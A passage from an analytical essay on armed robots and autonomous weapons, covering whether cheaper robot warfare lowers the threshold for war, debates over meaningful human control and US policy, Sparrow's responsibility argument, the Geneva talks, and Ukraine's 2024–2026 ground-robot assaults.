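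*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model of a declining power and a rising one. Preventive war is more likely when the declining power's cost of war is lower, and above a certain cost that power has no incentive to start one. If attacking by surprise gave a military advantage, neither side could trust the other to wait, which would create another commitment problem.

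### Gartzke's three predictions

Gartzke expects automation to make conflict more frequent but less decisive, to revive ground forces, and to weaken restraint about attacking civilians.

One prediction is that leaders will use force more often if they can do so without losing many people, but that this fighting will settle less. A government that has lost only machines can refuse to give in, build more of them and try again. Gartzke points out that bombing did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait in 1991, and the coalition had to send in ground forces. Ferguson likewise fears that reducing the number of combatants could make wars harder to stop. He cites General Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power as the "cheap and easy way" to win.

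But Gartzke qualifies the claim that automation makes wars more frequent. If everyone can see that the robots would win, the weaker side should concede without a fight. Automation might therefore mostly change where conflict happens, bringing peace to some places and force to others that powerful states used to consider too marginal to fight over. This shift fits the bargaining model better than a simple increase in the number of wars, and it would be harder to detect in statistics.

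He predicts that cheap ground robots could patrol streets in place of people, so occupying territory after an invasion might become worthwhile again. Controlling a hostile population takes a great many people, and he thinks the cost of this labor helped to end European colonialism and to make conquest less attractive in the later twentieth century. As he puts it, "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." He adds that a government could use the same robots to repress its own citizens. Robot occupations look a long way off, because the ground robots at Fort Moore had trouble with radio range and power in short exercises, and an occupation can last for years.

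If an army faces robots and can find no enemy soldiers to shoot at, it may attack the enemy's leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians instead. Gartzke thinks a country's use of robots would encourage this, because it suggests that the country is sensitive to casualties and may not be very committed to the war. His example is Somalia in 1993, where the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans and President Clinton decided to withdraw. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article similarly predicts that terrorist groups will turn from American troops to tourists, embassy staff and exchange students. Those attacks would give the president a reason to send more robots, and the conflict could continue indefinitely.

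The side with the better machines might also attack civilians. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the slaughter of the trenches. When their crews could not hit factories and bases accurately, they bombed whole cities. Modern weapons are much more accurate, but Gartzke argues that destroying equipment may not force a determined enemy to surrender. He is probably too quick to assume that a losing side will always find civilians it can reach and is willing to kill. As he acknowledges, some would give up. Evidence from combat is needed to show how far robots have shifted danger to civilians.

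### Counting everyone's deaths

The casualty argument concerns the lives of one's own soldiers, while the threshold argument concerns those of everyone in every war, including wars that would not otherwise have happened. An invented example shows how the two can conflict.

Suppose a typical war kills 1,000 attacking soldiers, 2,000 defending soldiers and 1,000 civilians, or 4,000 people in all. If robots reduced the attackers' deaths to 200 and changed nothing else, each war would kill 3,200 people. Total deaths would still rise if wars became more than 25 percent more frequent, because 4,000 ÷ 3,200 is 1.25.

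| Deaths | 20 wars without robots | 20 wars with robots | 25 wars with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Defenders | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Civilians | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 64,000 | 80,000 |

With 25 wars instead of 20, the same number of people die, but 15,000 of the dead are now defenders and civilians rather than attackers. The attackers would have to fight 100 wars to lose as many soldiers as they once lost in 20. A government that counts only its own casualties could therefore consider robots a great success long after they had begun to increase total deaths.

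The 25 percent figure depends heavily on how robots affect defender and civilian deaths. If robots also halved civilian deaths, as Arkin's hopes for more lawful machines might suggest, wars would have to become 48 percent more frequent to cancel out the lives saved. If defenders had robots too and their deaths fell from 2,000 to 400, the figure would be 150 percent. But if Gartzke is right and civilian deaths rose to 1,500 per war, the figure would be only about 8 percent.

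Longer wars would have the same effect as more frequent ones. The example also gives every death equal weight, so it treats a war of conquest and a war to stop a massacre alike.

### Would robot wars be cheap?

One reply to the threshold argument is that robots will reduce the burdens of war much less than its proponents assume. Gartzke himself notes that robots are still expensive and can't do many things that people can. They also need operators, mechanics and somebody to protect them. A country that loses its factories and power stations suffers badly even if nobody dies.

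In the bargaining model, A's cost includes money as well as lives. Suppose its original cost of 0.2 consists of 0.12 for dead soldiers and 0.08 for everything else. If robots cut the cost in lives to 0.02 but raise the other costs to 0.15, the total falls only to 0.17. A's minimum share is then 0.43, so A still accepts an equal split. But this reply works only if leaders mind spending money about as much as they mind losing soldiers. A government can borrow the money and repay it over decades, and voters may hardly notice.

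Robots may also become much cheaper. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from RAND, an American policy research institute, in which an air force of 950 simple drones defeats one of 300 advanced autonomous fighters, although each fighter can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. This matches Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. By the same formula, only about 300 of the drones would survive, so winning this way saves pilots but uses up about 650 aircraft.

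Other RAND work is more skeptical that AI will cause wars. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak include lower costs of aggression among six pathways to war. They conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further safeguards. Cheap robots could still matter a great deal in a war, even if they probably won't start one. Burdette also contributed to RAND's January 2026 study of AI in future warfare, which, according to the MIT Security Studies Program (2026), advised the US military to look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass.

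In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous military lead from advanced AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. Robots may reduce the number of soldiers an invader loses, but they do not protect its cities from nuclear retaliation.

These are good reasons to doubt that robots will cause a war between the United States and China, but weaker reasons to doubt that they will cause smaller wars. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues' unequal case involves powerful states attacking such countries. Even between nuclear powers, deterrence may prevent an invasion without preventing a long series of minor clashes between machines.

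### Rescues and defenders

Fear of casualties also stops governments from fighting wars they ought to fight. American troops first went to Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine. If Aidid's men had destroyed 18 robots instead of killing 18 soldiers, Clinton would have been under much less pressure to leave. The genocide in Rwanda began six months after the battle in Mogadishu, and the memory of those deaths made the United States more reluctant to intervene. A lower threshold for using force might have saved many lives there.

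The number of wars is therefore a poor measure of harm. In the invented example, five additional wars kill 16,000 people. If one of them stopped a massacre of 100,000, the increase would be well worth it. But McMahan warns that aggressors would have the same machines, and robots may be poorly suited to rescue, which often means guarding people for months. Gartzke's argument about resolve also applies, because killers who saw only robots might doubt that the rescuers would stay once people began to die.

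Defenders can buy robots too, which is perhaps the most important reply to this argument. Whether robots make wars easier to start depends on whether they change the odds of winning as well as the losses from fighting.

| | *p* | *cA* | *cB* | A's minimum share | Largest share B will give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Only A has robots | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
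| Both have robots, same odds | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Both have robots, defense is easier | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If both sides have robots and the odds stay the same, A still wants more than half the province. B will concede much less than before, so there is less room for a deal. If robots also make defense easier and reduce A's chance of winning to 0.5, the equal split satisfies both sides again. But the range of acceptable deals is only a quarter as wide as it was without robots, so a fairly small misjudgment by either side could lead to war.

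Cheap machines may help the weaker side. An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Войны будущего заменят старые риски новыми, оставив неизменным потенциал катастрофы* (2026), argues that cheap, accurate, mass-produced drones and missiles let small states force larger and more advanced armies into stalemate. It predicts more indecisive and expensive wars over the next decade. A stalemate is better for the defender than being conquered, but it can kill a great many people.

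RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It argues that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. To deter an attack on the third country, the dissertation recommends that the United States use new technology to improve its own chance of winning and make mobilization cheaper. Both would make its promise to defend that country more believable. But these improvements can deter an attacker only if it knows about them, and armies often keep their newest weapons' abilities secret.

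## The case for human control over lethal decisions

In the bargaining model, an attacker that uses machines expects to lose fewer soldiers, and it makes no difference whether those machines have operators or choose their own targets. Supporters of meaningful human control care about that difference above all. Most of them would let a machine go first into a minefield or a trench, but they insist that a person must decide whom it kills.

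### What the phrase requires

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Diplomats adopted it quickly, probably because it let them discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. International forums still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The word "meaningful" rules out control in name only, such as when a person operates the weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, but the software has made the decision.

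Nobody has settled exactly what the phrase means, but most definitions share four elements. Suppose a robot with a machine gun is about to lead an attack on a trench near a farmhouse.

- Somebody must know the target and its surroundings, including who is in the farmhouse, and must understand what the robot's software might mistake for an enemy.
- The robot may fight only in a set area and for a set time, such as 300 meters of trench for 20 minutes.
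- Somebody must be able to stop the robot after the attack has begun.
- A particular person must answer for what the robot does.

These elements depend on one another, which makes it hard to turn the phrase into fixed numbers. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. A family walking at five kilometers an hour covers about 1.7 kilometers in 20 minutes, so ground that was empty when the commander approved the attack may not be when the robot fires. A commander who can watch the area and call the robot off can accept a longer limit than one who has lost sight of it.

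### A ban, a mixture and a standard

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The ban would cover weapons with a human supervisor if the supervision was too slight to matter. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following spring. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have since called for a ban. The campaign now proposes a treaty that would ban only autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would require meaningful control over the rest.

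That brings it close to the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war. In May 2021 the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain, and prohibiting the use of any autonomous weapon against people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit them, for example by attacking only objects that are military by nature, restricting the area and duration of an attack, avoiding places with civilians, and making sure someone could step in and switch the weapon off.

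The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is not always clear. A Harpy drone dives into a radar, which is an object, but the radar may have a crew. The Red Cross rule would still prohibit using a robot to hunt individual soldiers along a trench, which is the most important job in a ground assault.

The American standard is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service explains, this judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot. An admiral who sends 50 drones into a strait for two hours,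 with orders to attack any warship of a certain class, may have exercised judgment in this sense without seeing any target.

The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notification of any waiver.

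Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Suppose the robot leading the attack carries a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself while an operator stands ready to stop it. The gun needs no senior review because it attacks only equipment and protects a deployed vehicle. If engineers modified it to pick out soldiers in the trench without an operator choosing them, it would need both reviews.

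The three approaches treat four kinds of weapon roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Ban proposed in 2012 | Red Cross | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot whose gun a person aims and fires | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself, with a crew watching | Probably allowed | Allowed within limits | Allowed without senior review |
| Drone that searches an area for radars | Unclear | Allowed within limits | Allowed after senior review |
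| Robot that picks out soldiers in a trench by itself | Banned | Banned | Allowed after senior review |

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording about human judgment from the 2012 version of the directive. The US government considers the flexibility deliberate, and argued in a 2018 paper that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This is a fair point, since a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile while a commander planning an assault may have days. But if the standard can mean something different each time, officers have little idea what would violate it, and outsiders have almost no way to show that someone has.

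### The American rule in 2025 and 2026

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported in the summer of 2026 that the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive was still the latest, but that a rewrite was coming. President Trump had ordered the rewrite on June 5 in a memorandum on AI and national security. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to complete it and must review the directive every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law, the defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

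One aim of the rewrite is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This does not require human control over each killing, because a weapon could follow its orders, attack only where its commander sent it, and still choose every target itself. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives no such role to outside regulators.

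Some lawmakers want to define human judgment more closely. A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, halt it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It still supports autonomy, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate rules.

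A dispute between the Pentagon and an AI supplier showed how much human control over weapons depends on the law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. Lawful uses can include autonomous weapons, because American policy does not prohibit them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. Trump's June memorandum then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

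The Pentagon can argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide which weapons an army may use. But the episode leaves fewer outside checks, because a company can no longer easily impose a limit by contract and Congress has not yet imposed one by law.

### Who is responsible when a machine kills?

The best-known moral argument for human control comes from *Killer Robots*, a 2007 paper by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their wish to surrender. The AI has reasons for the attack, but they do not justify it. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

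Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his answer before criticizing it. The argument runs as follows.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the killings in it.
2. The designers are not responsible. They built a machine that learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it would do.
3. The commander is not responsible either. An officer answers for the orders they give, but not for a subordinate who disobeys them, and an autonomous machine is more like a subordinate than like an artillery shell.
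4. The machine is not responsible, because it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use a weapon that will regularly kill in this way.

A future machine that could suffer could also deserve punishment, but Sparrow argues that it would then probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would have no moral advantage, and the casualty argument would fail because it depends on robots being things that an army may sacrifice.

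The argument applies to machines that are independent enough to relieve others of responsibility but not developed enough to bear it themselves. Sparrow compares them to child soldiers. Simpson and Müller accept that such gaps in responsibility can exist. In 1993, for example, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler in England. The boys were too young to be fully responsible, and if their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the crime, nobody was fully responsible for it.

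But they think the comparison with child soldiers works against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children, armed them and led them into massacres. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. Their responsibility doesn't depend on Kony's evil aims, because giving a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent even if the task is legitimate. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is still to blame for a crash, even if the learner was nearly competent to drive.

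By the same reasoning, the people who send a partly competent machine to fight, usually including senior officers and politicians, are responsible for whom it kills. This seems to me a convincing answer to the claim about commanders. An officer whose soldier disobeys has the excuse that he was entitled to expect obedience, but that excuse isn't available to an officer who deploys a machine known to make mistakes.

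It does less to show that anyone will go to prison. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. An officer who used a tested and approved weapon as instructed will often have acted with none of these, even if the officer shares some moral responsibility with the manufacturer and the minister who approved the weapon. So the answer to Sparrow's question about whom to put on trial may often still be nobody.

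### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller then ask when somebody deserves blame for a machine's mistake, using a bridge as their model. Engineers cannot build a bridge that will never fall down, so they only have to meet a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level. It might require the bridge to last 100 years, within a given range of temperatures, carrying vehicles of up to five tons.

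If a bridge collapses when a driver takes a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably so is the inspector who approved it. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

The level would specify how reliably an autonomous weapon must attack only legitimate targets, and under what conditions. Governments would have to set the level and test weapons against it, engineers to meet it, and commanders to keep within the approved conditions. If a civilian died because one of them had failed, that party would be to blame. If all of them had done their jobs and the weapon still killed a civilian, its owners might owe compensation, but nobody would have done wrong.

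Simpson and Müller replace Sparrow's gap with a smaller one, in which some people die wrongly and nobody deserves blame, and they argue that this can be acceptable. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban," and they would allow such a weapon only if civilians were safer than they would be facing human soldiers and the weapon was as reliable as engineers could feasibly make it.

A supporter of human control could reply that society accepts imperfect bridges because people choose to cross them and benefit from them, while nobody in a war zone has agreed to the robots. Simpson and Müller recognize this difficulty, so they insist that the weapons must make civilians safer.

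Their scheme is also hard to apply in practice because armies have far less data than drug regulators. Whether a drug is safe enough depends on how many of its users fall ill, so one patient who hallucinates after taking a malaria pill doesn't settle the question. A weapon's mistakes have to be judged in the same way. Suppose the required level permits one civilian death for every 100 enemy soldiers attacked, a figure Simpson and Müller use as an illustration. If a weapon just meets that level, the army should expect three civilian deaths after attacks on 300 soldiers.

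Five civilian deaths would be weak evidence that the weapon had fallen below the standard. Assuming the mistakes are independent, a weapon that met the standard exactly would still kill five or more civilians about 18 percent of the time. It would kill seven or more only about 3 percent of the time, so investigators would have to find at least seven deaths before chance became an unlikely explanation. By then the army may have updated the software several times, and the count has to restart after each update. A required reliability level therefore makes clear who ought to be blamed if a weapon falls short, but in a real war it may take many deaths to find out whether it has.

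### Dignity

Sparrow's argument depends on something going wrong, but the argument from dignity applies even when an autonomous weapon kills only enemy soldiers it may lawfully kill. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's investigator of extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because machines have no morality and cannot die.

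A philosophical version of the argument draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person and should express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Nagel was mainly concerned with who may be a target, but Sparrow suggested that the means of killing must show the same respect. A soldier can recognize an enemy as someone whose life matters and still shoot him, while a machine only matches sensor readings to a pattern.

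Simpson and Müller reply that respect is partly a matter of convention. A punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury because our culture treats it as an insult. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and hardly anybody now thinks this is more disrespectful than killing with a sword. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots too, as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and the sense of insult to fade.

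That prediction may be right, but people can get used to things they were right to object to. The comparison with artillery is stronger than the one with supermarkets, but it leaves out that an officer chose where the shells would land, for a reason connected with the people there.

How much an autonomous weapon differs from artillery depends on how soldiers use it. If an officer knows that eight enemy soldiers are in a trench and sends a robot to attack that trench in the next ten minutes, it is hard to see why being killed by the robot violates their dignity more than being killed by a shell would. If a robot searches a whole district for a week and shoots anyone who fits a pattern, nobody has made a decision about the people it kills. The dignity argument is much more persuasive in the second case, so it supports tight limits on where and how long these weapons can operate at least as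 well as it supports a complete ban.

Supporters of the dignity argument also have to say how much extra risk of death dignity is worth. Some people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a robot. Simpson and Müller compare them to shoppers who would rather pay a higher price without tax than a lower one that includes it. But if a government chose the higher risk on behalf of everyone in a war zone, some of them would die for a principle they may not share. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill many fewer civilians, the dignity argument alone would probably not justify giving them up.

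### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The meetings were informal until 2017, when a group of government experts took over. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start them at the convention's meeting that November. About 100 countries favored binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

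The meeting ended after four in the morning on Saturday, November 21, with a compromise. Governments will spend up to two years developing rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the text commits them only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That judgment seems about right, since Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

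Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop these weapons, but the United States has been more willing to accept nonbinding rules. It proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). In 2023 it issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. American officials argue that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. They have also said the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

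Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves. Governments did this with antipersonnel landmines, which most countries banned under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. In 2015, Simpson and Müller cited that treaty as evidence that states can agree to give up a useful weapon, and added that this is easier before an army has come to rely on it. Activists now say that armies in a few conflicts have used drones able to strike on their own, though not yet widely. The landmine treaty also shows the limits of this approach, because the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbors have withdrawn since 2025.

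Any treaty would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty had to distinguish between two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. The South Korean sentry gun looks the same whether or not a person has to consent before it fires. Inspectors could examine the software, but the owner could change it as soon as they left. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who proposed requiring soldiers on the battlefield, also want to ban the use of autonomous weapons independently of people, and that ban would be just as hard to check.

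If every weapon logged who approved each attack and what that person could see, as the Senate bill would partly require, investigators could at least reconstruct a suspicious killing. Such records might improve accountability within an army, but they would do less for trust between rivals, who are unlikely to show each other their logs.

### Robots with human operators

The case for human control leaves open whether robots should go first, because it is about who makes the decision to kill, while the casualty argument is about where soldiers are. An army can combine these two choices in four ways.

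| | A person chooses the target | Software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in front | Infantry with rifles | Warship with its defensive gun on automatic |
| Machines in front | Gun vehicle under remote control | Drone that hunts for radars by itself |

The casualty argument favors uncrewed weapons, and the strictest version of human control requires a person to make each lethal decision. A remotely controlled gun vehicle satisfies both. The armed robots in the US Army's platoon at Fort Moore worked this way, as did the drones that Strawser defended.

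Many jobs in a first wave, such as clearing mines or drawing fire, involve no decision to kill. Software can do all of the driving in these jobs, and supporters of human control need not object. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles. Reducing casualties conflicts with keeping human control only when a machine has to fire at people and no person can make the decision.

Armies have two main reasons to want autonomous weapons. The first is that operators are scarce. The Fort Moore platoon needed nine soldiers to run five ground robots. At that rate, 1,000 robots would take 1,800 soldiers, which undermines any plan to overwhelm an enemy with numbers. Supervised autonomy would let one person oversee several machines, but that person would know less about each target. The second reason is that enemies jam radio links, and an assault may leave an operator only seconds to decide.

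An army with working radio links and enough operators can spare its soldiers by sending robots, without letting software choose whom to kill. If the links fail when the robots are halfway to an enemy trench, the attacking commander can halt them, send soldiers in after them, or let them choose their own targets.

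## Whether robots save attackers' lives: the record in Ukraine

Ukraine has sent armed ground robots into attacks since late 2024, providing combat evidence to compare with the US Army's exercises. Robots have almost certainly saved many Ukrainian lives, though probably mostly by carrying supplies and wounded soldiers. Published accounts of robot assaults lack the casualty figures needed to show how much safer attacks are when robots go first.

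### Early attacks, December 2024 to July 2026

The first prominent test took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region. Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked Russian positions there without using infantry in the assault. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the brigade used dozens of ground robots and small attack drones. The robots' jobs included surveillance, clearing mines and firing machine guns, and people operated them throughout.

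404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* cites further details from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that 50 aerial drones were involved. Russian drones dived at the ground robots and nearly destroyed one, but the brigade took the position. The soldiers it then sent in to secure the position found Russian corpses.

None of these accounts mentions a Ukrainian casualty or gives the number of robots lost, and the Journal relied on footage that Ukraine provided. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's first robot-only assault*, one of the fighters says the operation was a success because a lost drone can be replaced, but a soldier is "an irreplaceable loss". That is a good reason to send drones, but it would hold even if the attack had failed.

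Several later attacks also worked, according to the attackers. The most experienced unit, NC13, belongs to Ukraine's Third Army Corps and specializes in armed ground robots. In LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026), its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, describes two large operations. In one, a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days without infantry. In the other, robots attacked and took prisoners, and 15 minutes later Ukrainian infantry occupied the position without firing a shot.

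In May 2026 another brigade attacked with three robots. One distracted the Russians while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Kanal's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (2026). *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a fight near Dobropillya against five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in small buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots. Infantry would have had to approach the buildings under fire.

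In July 2026 Ukraine landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast south of Mykolaiv. An uncrewed boat carried it to shore, where the robot fired at targets with a remotely operated machine gun. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that fighters from the 123rd Brigade, who carried out the mission, think it was probably the first in which one robot delivered another into combat. The landing put no Ukrainian soldiers on the beach, but Noone wrote at the end of September that its outcome remained unclear.

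Ukrainian commandos had raided the Kinburn spit in August 2024, but their raid was too different from the robot attack for a comparison to show whether using a robot saved lives. The commandos landed in force, destroyed equipment and withdrew, which is more than one robot with a machine gun could do. Bidochko gives no casualties for either raid.

### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi was a much larger test. Between March and October 2026 the Third Army Corps pushed two Russian armies back from Lyman, a town in the north of the Donetsk region. This took pressure off Sloviansk and Kramatorsk, the last two big cities Ukraine holds in the region, according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026).

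Ukraine used robots for some of the most dangerous tasks. Heavy bomber drones carried ground robots full of explosives over minefields to points more than ten kilometers behind Russian positions. Other robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove into the dugouts and exploded. První zprávy's *Do útoku už první nejde voják. Ukrajina posílá roboty* (2026) reports both tactics, but cautions that the details come mostly from the Ukrainian side.

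Even the amount of ground the corps took is uncertain. Axe puts it at around 34 square miles (88 square kilometers), while Revishvili (2026), in *Ukraine’s Biggest Military Success of 2026*, gives 277 square kilometers. The figures may differ partly because people define "liberated" differently. In late September the corps's commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, gave a total of 176 square kilometers. The separate gains he had announced add up to that only if they include 75 square kilometers that the corps had first described as cleared, a weaker claim than full control.

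Yevhen Dykyi, a Ukrainian veteran, said that the advancing Ukrainian assault units had suffered less than a tenth as many casualties as the Russians defending against them, according to NV's *Ukrainian troops achieved historic 10-to-1 casualty ratio in Vivaldi push* (2026). Troops attacking fortified positions usually expect to lose more people than the defenders, so this ratio is extraordinary if he is right. But Dykyi was comparing Ukrainians with Russians, and testing the casualty argument would require comparing Ukrainians who attacked with robots to Ukrainians who attacked without them.

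The low losses, if real, also have other possible explanations. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, noted that Ukrainian armored vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. The institute took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained an advantage in drones. Axe emphasizes air power, crewed and uncrewed, and calls Vivaldi a classic combined-arms operation "with a robotic twist".

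In both explanations, aerial drones deserve much of the credit, so neither is much of an argument against machines in general. But they make it hard to tell what the ground robots added. An army that copied the robots but could not stop the enemy's drones might lose far more soldiers than Ukraine did.

### The assault by 28 robots

On November 6, 2026, Ukrainian media reported that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots, without infantry, against a Russian division near Lyman in the largest robot assault so far. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carrying explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

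The attack failed. According to Russian accounts summarized by 24 Kanal, Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots, and small attack drones and bomb-dropping drones stopped them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won but thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. He suggests that the next 28 might get through.

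The numbers and the account of the defeat both come from Russian Telegram channels, which had an interest in reporting a victory. But the same channels also called the attack an alarm bell, which suggests their reports were not pure propaganda.

The Russians kept their positions, but 24 Kanal considers the assault a success because it set a technological precedent and no Ukrainian infantry died. The same attack by soldiers could have been a massacre. Under Strawser's principle, however, robots are preferable to soldiers only where they can achieve the same goal. If the corps still needs that ground, it will have to attack again, against defenders who have now seen the tactic. Whether the robots saved lives therefore depends partly on whether robots or soldiers make the next attempt.

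### Supply routes

Assaults make up a small part of what ground robots do in Ukraine. By August 20, 2026, the robots had completed more than 100,000 missions that year. Supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, according to defense ministry figures in První zprávy.

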